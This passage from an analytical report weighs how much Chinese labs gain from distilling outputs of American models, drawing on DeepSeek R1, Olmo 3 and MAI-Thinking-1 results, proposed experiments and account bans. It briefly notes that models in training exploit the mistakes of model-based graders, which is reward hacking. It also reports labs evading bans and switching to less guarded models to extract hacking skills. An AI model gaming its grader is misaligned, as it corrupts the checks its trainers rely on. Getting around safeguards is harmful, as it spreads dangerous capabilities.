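| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
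| R1 Dev2 | RLVR | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at everyday requests, but hardly better at competition mathematics and worse on GPQA's science questions. When ARC Prize tested both models on the first version of its ARC-AGI puzzles, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15%. Even if some of R1's cold-start examples came from o1, DeepSeek could have reached nearly the same mathematics score without them. The examples improved readability more, since R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

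R1-Zero did not learn entirely without a teacher, because the web pages used to train V3's base included answers written by OpenAI's models. As a partial check on this, Guo and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. That base can't have learned from o1's reasoning, though it could have learned from GPT-4's answers. After RLVR, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

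RLVR also needs a capable model to start from. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began producing repetitive text as their answers got longer and made no real progress on AIME. It worked only on models with at least 32 billion parameters.

### One model trained two ways

DeepSeek's closest approach to a paired experiment used two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B base model. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for over 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, without any reinforcement learning.

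| Test | Trained by RLVR | Trained on R1's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored highest on every test and needed far less computing power to train. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) link this advantage to more flexible reasoning.

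This experiment doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, because the two copies differ in training method as well as in whose text they learned from. Separating the two effects also requires scores for a model with neither the teacher's text nor the other copy's training method, and for a model with both. As a rough substitute for the first score, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, measured 15.7% on AIME 2024 for Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5 32B. They measured 70.3% for the version distilled from R1, close to DeepSeek's own figure. Their Olmo 3.1 model, which used both but has a different 32-billion-parameter base, scored 80.6%.

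Suppose Qwen2.5 32B would also reach about 80% with both distillation and RLVR. R1's outputs would then add 57 percentage points if they came before RLVR and 33 if they came after. RLVR would add 31 points if it came first and only 7 after distillation. Each method would partly replace the other, whereas in the invented example of the follower lab, each helped more when combined with the other. Some of this overlap comes from the test, which leaves little room for improvement above 80%.

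The result also depends on the student being much smaller than the teacher. With RLVR alone, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 47%, but V3's 671-billion-parameter base reached 77.9%, higher than the distilled Qwen model. Labs with large, strong base models, including those that make the leading Chinese models, therefore need a teacher less for this kind of reasoning.

### Smaller students and weaker bases

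Guo and colleagues trained other Qwen models on the same 800,000 examples.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH-500 but little of it on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. The apparent reduction in compute therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than usual for their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for their MATH scores. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

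The student's performance depends on more than its size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same examples scored 70.0% on AIME, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

It was already clear in 2023 that the base model mattered. Developers were then training open models on ChatGPT's answers, and *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that these models copied ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem-solving. Paid raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a powerful base model, but that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy each other's behaviour.

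DeepSeek's distilled models show that imitation can now improve problem-solving a great deal. By 2025, Qwen2.5 offered a much stronger base than the early Llama models, and R1's outputs included every step of its reasoning. The 2023 result is therefore a poor reason to dismiss distillation by Chinese labs, which have strong bases of their own. Hidden reasoning traces are a more serious obstacle for them, because a lab that gets only Claude's final answers misses much of what the Qwen students learned from.

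### Savings in training text

Olmo 3 is useful because the Allen Institute for AI published the model's data and every stage of its training. Ettinger and colleagues put thinking traces into the late stages of pre-training, fine-tuned the model on more synthetic traces, trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finished with RLVR. They report that it came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

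Epoch AI goes slightly further and describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, which it did on only some tests. Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with Qwen3's 70.9%, and the two were almost equal on AIME 2024. But Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5% on GPQA, almost 10 points below Qwen3.

Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the Olmo team also improved its data in other ways, such as removing duplicates and adding millions of scientific documents. But if Alibaba had better data or engineering in other respects, distillation could have saved Olmo more than a factor of six. Alibaba may also have used teacher models for Qwen3, in which case the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having a teacher.

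The count of training tokens also leaves out the computing used to make the data. Training Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.4 million chip-hours. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the team used millions of chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits, to make synthetic data. The chips differ, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but making the data may have taken as much computing power as the training did. When a lab buys answers from Anthropic or OpenAI, those companies do that part of the computing.

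Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked more systematically at when a teacher saves compute. These researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In ordinary training, a model's prediction error $L$ follows the equation

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

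where $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As $D$ grows, the second fraction shrinks towards zero, leaving an error that depends only on the model's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher can bring a student close to this minimum with less text, but can't take it any lower than ordinary training eventually would.

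A teacher was worth using only if the student's training budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher either already existed or had other uses that justified training it. Followers that query Claude meet the second condition because Anthropic has already paid to train it.

The researchers also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Beyond some level of teacher strength, the student can't match the teacher's predictions closely enough to benefit from them. This may help explain why Lambert finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

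The experiments support measuring distillation in months gained, since the teacher reduced the time and text needed for training without raising the limit on what the student could learn. But Busbridge and colleagues measured how well students predict ordinary web text, and their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a customer doesn't get. The findings may also not apply to reasoning, because a lab that runs out of human-written reasoning traces can't simply collect more.

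### Microsoft's model without borrowed reasoning

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is the best recent test of what a lab can do without a teacher. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. It used no model-written data in pre-training and tried to remove AI-generated pages from what it had collected. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, without reasoning traces from other companies' models.

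The scores below come from each company's own reports, so the test conditions differ somewhat. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 84.2% | 82.4% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7% | 83.3% | 93.5% | 89.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5% | 73.1% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
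| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0% | 46.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% |

MAI-Thinking-1 roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2 and trailed the newer Chinese models. A company can therefore build a strong reasoning model without imitating anyone else's traces. Microsoft's resources helped, though. It pre-trained the model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and its largest reinforcement learning run used 4,864 GB300s. Few Chinese labs could devote that many advanced chips to one model.

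The gap between MAI-Thinking-1 and DeepSeek V4 doesn't measure what a teacher contributes, because MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft AI's first reasoning model and the companies differ in experience, data and model size. The gap is largest on Terminal-Bench, which tests tool use, and Moonshot and MiniMax mostly asked Claude to work with tools. The size of that gap could reflect a benefit from distillation, or it could be because, as Microsoft AI says, it hadn't trained the model on tasks of that kind.

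Microsoft AI did use other companies' models to prepare its data. It used a small Qwen3 model to find near-duplicate text and a 30-billion-parameter one to judge the quality of web pages about code. Cleaning data with a teacher counts as distillation in the broad sense, so this American model had some help from Alibaba. The company also used a version of DeepSeek's GRPO and a prompt from the R1 paper, which is copying a published method. Millidge doubts that Microsoft AI removed every reasoning trace from its training text, since so many are now on the web. The training text includes web pages up to September 2025, eight months after R1 came out.

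### Borrowed traces and a model's own

Microsoft AI still used imitation, with its own models as teachers. When a reinforcement learning run collapsed or a better base model became available, the company collected the best reasoning traces so far, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them, and continued training from there. About a million traces were enough to recover the earlier performance. Using many more helped little and risked fixing the student's behavior so firmly that it explored less when reinforcement learning resumed.

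If traces from another company's model behave similarly, the value of distillation won't grow in proportion to the number of exchanges. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would then be far less than 13 times as useful as one million, unless they covered many different skills.

Traces from a stronger model can also be harder to learn from. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on their own reasoning did much better than models trained on R1's. R1's reasoning differed from theirs in notation and level of detail, so they had to learn a new style as well as a new skill. However, some of the models had already learned from R1, so they may have had less left to learn from it. One of these scored 50% on AIME 2024 after training on 200 or 500 examples and 46.7% after 800, a difference of one problem out of 30.

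These results fit Lambert's observation that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. But they don't rule out a large benefit for a model that has never been trained on good reasoning. DeepSeek's first R1 version reached 59% on AIME after imitating only a few thousand examples.

### Why a model must practise on its own attempts

Lambert and Millidge both argue that reinforcement learning limits what a lab can get from a teacher. In SFT, a model can imitate anyone's text. In RLVR it has to learn from its own attempts, because training adjusts how likely the model is to repeat what it did. The software therefore keeps track of how much the model has changed since it wrote each token $y_t$:

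$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y_t)}$$

The ratio is the probability the current model gives the token divided by the probability the token had when the attempt was written. If the model has barely changed, the ratio is close to 1 and the update is reliable. If Claude wrote the attempt and chose a token it gave a 60% probability, but the student gives that token 0.6%, the ratio is 0.01. A customer who receives only text couldn't calculate this ratio.

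Microsoft AI's training was sensitive to small differences between the model that generated attempts and the model that learned from them. The company discarded attempts from versions of its own model that were more than 40 training steps old. Early in the project, tiny numerical differences between the software for generating attempts and the software for learning from them sometimes made training collapse, and another company's model would differ far more from the one being trained.

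A follower therefore has to generate these attempts on its own chips, which takes a lot of computing power. Microsoft AI devoted 84% of the chips in its largest run to this. Millidge thinks a teacher mainly supplies the examples that start the process, while RLVR produces the large gains.

The R1 table doesn't fully support that division. V3's base scored 15.6% on AIME. Imitating the cold-start examples raised the score to 59%, a gain of 43 points, and the RLVR that followed added 15 more. Measured in this order, imitation contributed most of the improvement, but some of the examples were cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through RLVR.

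### Harder problems, new tasks and grades

The main reply, which CNAS makes, is that good SFT also increases what a model can learn from RLVR, because the model can solve harder practice problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. At a 1% success rate the chance is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. Microsoft AI trained only on problems that its model solved in 10 to 80% of attempts. If a teacher's examples raise a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, that problem becomes usable.

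Without a teacher, a lab can have its model make more attempts, as Millidge suggests, but that takes more compute. At a 1% success rate, the model needs about 100 attempts for each correct answer, compared with 10 at a 10% rate. For a lab short of chips, needing a tenth as many attempts on its hardest problems could matter a lot.

Millidge replies that getting the first successes rarely holds a lab back. It is harder to build varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, to check answers reliably, and to deal with attempts from outdated versions of the model. A teacher can help with the tasks and the checking, but it can't do much about outdated attempts. This suggests that a teacher may be most useful for something other than supplying examples.

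Language models already do much of this work. To create software problems, Microsoft AI started with 4.87 million GitHub code changes linked to reported issues. An agent built working test environments for 2.08 million of them, and 265,617 passed all the checks. The company also had language models invent more than 150 simulated workplaces, such as travel booking and inventory systems, with 130,000 tasks to do in them. A follower could ask Claude to do the same kind of work. Claude wouldn't produce any of the resulting attempts, so the objection about practising on one's own attempts wouldn't apply.

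It is less certain that a follower benefits from using a teacher model as a grader. DeepSeek avoided model-based graders for R1's mathematics and code because a model in training learns to exploit their mistakes, and fixed rules were enough to check the answers. Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a live grader during reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. DeepSeek could still have used Claude's grades to select examples in advance or to train its own grader.

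Graders matter more for work with no single correct answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pure reinforcement learning is still an unsolved problem for such tasks. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took too long to check, and R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, only 7 points more than V3. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a lab can train a model to do competition mathematics without a teacher, but much weaker evidence about the coding agents at the centre of the current dispute.

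### Applying small results to large models

A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of pre-training text, one with more science and mathematics and the other with more code. Small models trained on the first mixture predicted scientific text better. When the company trained models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens of each mixture, the first mixture led early on, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway through training.

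Microsoft AI suspects two sources of high-quality but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the first mixture and 0.3% of the second. A teacher's answers could also be repetitive, since thousands of solutions from one model may share a style and a few methods. That repetition would help a small student quickly but give a large one less to learn over a long training run.

The 26-point advantage on AIME in DeepSeek's Qwen experiment also overstates what a leading Chinese lab gains from distillation. The teacher was about 20 times the student's size and supplied complete reasoning traces, and the main test was in a subject where answers are easy to check. Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had to work around the hidden reasoning of any Claude model it learned from. R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 are closer to K3 in size, and both learned to reason well without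 a teacher's traces.

The experiments could also underestimate how much a teacher helps. None of the experiments measures what happens when a strong model writes the tasks and grades the attempts in a follower's reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that a teacher's effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably differs from its effect on problems that take 10 million. On the longer problems, a model may almost never succeed by chance, and each failed attempt uses a lot of computing power, so training on a teacher's outputs first could save much more computing power than it does in mathematics.

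For mathematics and similar reasoning, the experiments suggest that a large lab can replace a teacher by spending more on training with its own model's attempts. A teacher still saves money, but probably only a modest amount if the lab already has a strong base model and good reinforcement learning. A larger saving is plausible for long coding and tool-use tasks, but no published experiment has measured it.

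## What evidence could settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from training a follower's model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, while keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two models' scores, converted into months of frontier progress, would measure how much distillation contributed.

CNAS explains why outsiders can't do this. They would need the Chinese lab's base model, its private training data and the outputs it took from American models. CNAS considers all three unavailable, though DeepSeek has published the weights of V3-Base. No American company has a complete copy of the outputs, because they passed through several companies' servers. Even an outsider who had all three would have to pay for the training runs. These cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects that they will cost over \$1 billion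 by 2027.

The lab itself could train versions of its model with and without the teacher's outputs much more cheaply than an outsider could. If those outputs were used only in post-training, both versions could share one pre-training run. Engineers deciding whether to add a batch of Claude's answers would normally test a model with and without it, so the labs have probably run many small comparisons already.

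Anthropic also found that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than Chinese labs collected, according to its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The report gives no scores and does not describe the student models. The result is hard to apply without those details, because a student that had done little reinforcement learning would probably gain much more than one of Moonshot's models. Anthropic could easily publish them.

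### A smaller version

Researchers could take four open base models of similar design, with 2, 8, 32 and 128 billion parameters, and train each one with a teacher, with RLVR, with both, and with neither. This would show how much of the benefit comes from combining the two. In a fifth version, they should spend the teacher's budget on the next best source of data, such as an open model's answers. In a sixth, they could have the teacher write practice tasks and grade attempts, since no published experiment has isolated the effect of using a teacher this way.

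Identical training runs still give slightly different scores, so the researchers would have to repeat each one. If scores vary between repeats with a standard deviation of $s$, and the researchers train each version $k$ times, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With $s$ at 3 percentage points and four repeats, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way. The experiment would easily detect a 10-point gain at any one size but could miss a 3-point gain.

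Estimating the gain for a much larger model adds more error. If the researchers fitted a straight line to the gains at the four sizes and extended it to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the interval would widen to 7.6 points either way, or almost 4 months of progress on a test where the leaders improve by 2 points a month. Adding a model with 512 billion parameters would narrow it to 4.8 points either way, or 2.4 months. Both estimates assume that the gains keep following a straight line. They may not, since Microsoft AI had training data that helped small models more than large ones.

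The fine-tuning is affordable. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, takes about $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or roughly 2,700 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At \$2 an hour, that costs about \$5,400. Reinforcement learning would cost far more, especially on long coding tasks, which matter most in this dispute. The researchers would also need permission to train on Claude's or GPT's outputs. With a provider's help, they could compare training on full reasoning traces with training on final answers alone, and measure how much hiding the traces protects against distillation.

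CNAS supports such experiments across different methods and model sizes, but warns that the results may not carry over as labs change how they distill.

### When providers cut off access

A provider sometimes bans a lab's accounts, hides its model's reasoning or withdraws the model. If the lab depends on that model, its progress should then slow, particularly in the skills it was trying to extract. But progress might slow for another reason, so one has to compare the lab with another that did not lose a teacher. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If $\Delta$ is the change in a lab's rate of progress after the cut-off, the estimated effect is

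$$\text{effect} = \Delta_{\text{cut-off lab}} - \Delta_{\text{comparison lab}}$$

Suppose a lab had been asking Claude about coding but not chemistry until Anthropic cut off its access. The invented figures below show how many points that lab and a comparison lab gained on private tests in the six months before the cutoff and the six months after.

| Lab and skill | Gain before | Gain after | Change |
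| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off lab, coding | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Comparison lab, coding | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Cut-off lab, chemistry | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Comparison lab, chemistry | 7 | 6 | −1 |

Coding progress slowed by 6 points at the cut-off lab and by 2 at the comparison lab, so the estimated effect of the cutoff is −4 points. In chemistry, the effect is zero. If the cut-off lab had also slowed in chemistry, a general problem such as a chip shortage would be a more likely cause.

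The estimate assumes that both labs would have changed equally without the cut-off, and it is harder to interpret if the lab that was cut off switched to another teacher model. Suppose losing every teacher would have lowered that lab's coding score by 9 points, but switching to Gemini restored 5. The comparison would show a loss of 4 points. That figure correctly measures what Anthropic's own ban achieved, but it is less than half of what American models contributed as a group.

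Several other problems would bias the estimate:

- A lab that has stored millions of answers can keep training on them for months after a ban.
- The comparison lab may have been learning from the cut-off lab's open models, in which case both slow down and the difference shrinks.
- A ban also takes away ordinary help. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research new model designs, so losing Claude could slow Alibaba's research even if it never trained on another answer.
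- Learning to reason from Claude may also help with chemistry. Anthropic reports that gains from distillation can spread to subjects that hardly appear in the exchanges, so a slowdown in chemistry wouldn't rule out distillation.

### Cut-offs that have happened

Most bans so far have not blocked access well enough to serve as experiments. Anthropic exposed distillation campaigns by DeepSeek and Moonshot in February 2026, but later attributed much larger ones to both companies. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the American agencies found that labs switched access routes automatically after a block. A lab that kept progressing after such a ban might therefore still have had access to the model it was distilling.

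Google made a more complete change when it hid Gemini's reasoning traces from everyone. Interconnects says that some prominent early research on reasoning had used those traces and that Google probably hid them for fear of distillation. But DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning, so a follower that lost Gemini's traces could use R1's.

Z.AI's attempt to extract hacking skills comes closest to the comparison by skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the lab tried to use Claude Fable as a teacher, but Fable's safeguards against hacking requests made the attempt unproductive. Anthropic then saw Z.AI employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards weaker. One could compare later GLM models' gains in hacking and ordinary coding with another lab's, but the result would measure the effect of using a less guarded teacher rather than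 no teacher. The method also needs a change over time, so a single low score is not enough, such as the 32.2% for Kimi K3's hacking ability reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

The most promising case began in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from 26 November, says efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation have slowed Chinese labs. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards.

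The delay is some of the best evidence that at least one lab still depends on American outputs, but it doesn't suggest a very large effect on timing. Before new chip restrictions took effect, Z.AI had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late. The safeguards were only one cause of the delay. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November, and training a much larger model can easily put a lab behind schedule. But a release date doesn't show whether the lab had to settle for a weaker model.

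Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work, but that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. If Moonshot's progress soon recovers, it could be because it never depended much on distillation or because distilling from Gemini works nearly as well as distilling from Claude.

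On 19 November a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and the American labs clamping down together, so a slowdown in 2027 could come from the limits on computing power or the limits on distillation. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect a complete loss of overseas computing to stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, but they gave no comparable figure for losing access to a teacher model.

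Comparing Moonshot with Z.AI could help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the safeguards. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, while Constantin reports that Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If the chip rule matters more, Moonshot should slow more than Z.AI, and in most skills. If the safeguards matter more, both should slow mainly in coding and tool use. A lab that rents overseas chips but doesn't distill would be a valuable third case, though it would be hard to be sure that a lab fits that description.

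This period will also test the prediction in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Millidge, 2026) that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese labs. A large, lasting slowdown in a lab that kept its chips would be strong evidence against the prediction. A quick recovery would support it only if the lab had no comparable model left to distill from.

A provider could design a better test than any accidental cut-off. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, so there can be time to prepare one. Anthropic could randomly divide 200 narrow coding topics into two equal groups, block suspected extraction in only one, and compare the follower's model's scores on the two groups after its release. Randomisation would make the groups otherwise similar, though training on one topic might also improve the model's scores on another. The main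 obstacle is that Anthropic would have to let a competitor continue extracting answers on half the topics.

### Labs that took more and labs that took less

If distillation drives progress, labs that distill more should improve more. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with those in its September report.

| Company | Claude exchanges disclosed in February | Later exchanges in 2026 | Later daily average |
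| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | no figure |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 864,000 |
| Z.AI | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies in the February count, yet CAISI rated its V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April. If a lab's progress depended mainly on how many answers it got from Claude, MiniMax, which had about 87 times as many as DeepSeek, should have been well ahead. DeepSeek's much larger campaign in July can't explain V4's capabilities either, because V4 was already out.

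The later figures don't follow a simple pattern either. From May to July, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's K3 attracted the comparisons with Fable that summer. Both cases count against the claim that volume largely determines a lab's progress. They count much less against the claim that every lab gained something, because a lab can be better than its rivals for other reasons and still benefit from distillation.

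Three labs is also a very small sample. They can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect match between dose and ability would happen by chance one time in six. The leader also changes quickly. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, then gave that place to V4 five months later.

How much a lab distills may partly reflect how much help it needs. Sicker patients often take more medicine, which can make a useful drug look ineffective. Similarly, the independent labs that Interconnected describes as short of data may distill the most, while a strong lab might need less distillation and still rank first.

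A bigger weakness is that outsiders know only part of how much a lab has distilled from other models. Anthropic can't see what DeepSeek took from other companies' models, and its count for a lab misses some of the Claude outputs that the lab trains on. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also concluded that MiniMax had used a shell company to sell access to American models, probably to collect customers' exchanges with them.

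The count can also be too high. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Both saved exchanges for training, but in Moonshot's case Anthropic says only that it kept at least a portion. Any exchanges Moonshot used only to serve customers added nothing to its training data.

A better test would compare each lab with itself over time. In 14 days in July, DeepSeek obtained about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had counted before. If volume matters a lot, DeepSeek's next models should improve more than those of labs whose volume changed less, especially in the skills it asked about. Repeating the comparison over several releases from each lab would help separate the effect of volume from the lab's usual quality.

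The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough version of this comparison. On Epoch AI's index, SCSP puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. The earliest campaign the American agencies identify is DeepSeek's, which began in late 2024 or earlier. Much of the narrowing may therefore have happened before any known campaign, and the gap grew in 2025, when more labs were distilling. But Chinese labs could have used GPT-4's answers before anyone was watching for it, and American labs may have progressed faster in 2025.

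### Records and testimony from inside the labs

The best records would be a list of every dataset used to train a model, with its source and size, and the results of internal trials with and without the teacher's data. The list would show whether the lab used Claude's outputs, and the trials would show how much they helped. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the others could publish both, but the records might prove that they broke the providers' terms and would help rivals copy their methods.

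Anthropic may already have some of this evidence. SenseTime used Claude as a teacher, to write its distillation software, and to launch and monitor training runs. Records of those sessions could contain the student model's scores before and after it trained on Claude's outputs, though Anthropic hasn't said that they do. Anthropic also states that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but hasn't published its evidence. It could release a summary of any scores it has, but might have to remove other people's private data and details of how it detects distillation.

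Combining the records of several American companies would give a better estimate of how much output a follower lab collected from their models. CNAS identifies three obstacles to this. Cloud companies promise customers privacy, and the companies worry that cooperating could break competition law. The Stored Communications Act also limits what providers may disclose about customers. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but it isn't clear how far this covers sharing across the industry. CNAS proposes official guidance that would let companies compare coded versions of suspicious prompts without revealing the text.

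An independent audit could answer the main question while protecting a lab's secrets. The lab would let auditors see its data, training logs and internal trials, and the auditors would publish only their conclusions. A lab that believes it gained little from distillation has a reason to agree, but it could hide a dataset. To check the records, auditors could repeat a short part of the training and see whether the result closely matches the saved model. They could also train a comparison model without the teacher's data, the nearest practical substitute for the ideal experiment. Nobody can currently force a Chinese lab to accept an audit, and an American auditor would have trouble gaining its trust.

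A lawsuit could force a lab to disclose the same records. But a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American AI companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. If the American companies sued, they might have to disclose their own training methods.

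In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the services that resell access, which may be easier to reach. Microsoft brought a partly similar case in December 2024 against the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. It named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, but the case concerned fake sexual images, not distillation. A reseller's records could show which labs bought answers and how many, but not how much the answers improved a model.

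Former employees could explain what the documents mean, including why a team kept one batch of data and abandoned another. But by talking they risk breaking confidentiality agreements and damaging their careers, and the people who spoke to Reuters about Z.AI and Moonshot stayed anonymous. Someone who worked on fine-tuning may also know little about pre-training, and a company that is late with a model might prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own mistakes. Reporters could help by asking former employees for a specific result, such as the model's score in the last internal trial without Claude's data, because other employees could confirm it.

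### What to expect from different answers

Suppose a follower trails by 8 months and would have trailed by 14 without distillation or any other way to make up for its shortage of computing power, so it has narrowed the gap by 6 months. The table compares what we should see if losing the teacher's outputs would widen the gap again by 1, 3 or 5 months. For the compute savings, we assume that the leaders' effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. For the predictions about a cut-off, we assume that the lab still needs new outputs.

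| Evidence | Distillation explains little (1 month) | About half (3 months) | Most (5 months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full training run without the teacher | Model trails by 9 months | Model trails by 11 months | Model trails by 13 months |
| Smaller experiments, extended to large models with strong RLVR | Teacher saves a factor of 1.2–1.3 in compute | Factor of 1.8–2.3 | Factor of 2.6–4.1 |
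| Lasting loss of all American teachers | Hardly any slowdown beyond that of comparison labs | Clear slowdown in extracted skills, easing as the lab finds other data | Severe slowdown in extracted skills, probably spreading to others |
| Changes in dose over several releases | No consistent link with progress | Labs tend to gain ground after larger doses, with many exceptions | Labs usually gain ground after larger doses and lose it after smaller ones |
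| Internal trials and testimony | Engineers could easily replace the teacher's data | Replacing it would noticeably weaken several skills | The lab's best training methods fail without it |
| Account records and traces in outputs | Possibly millions of exchanges and clear traces | The same | The same |
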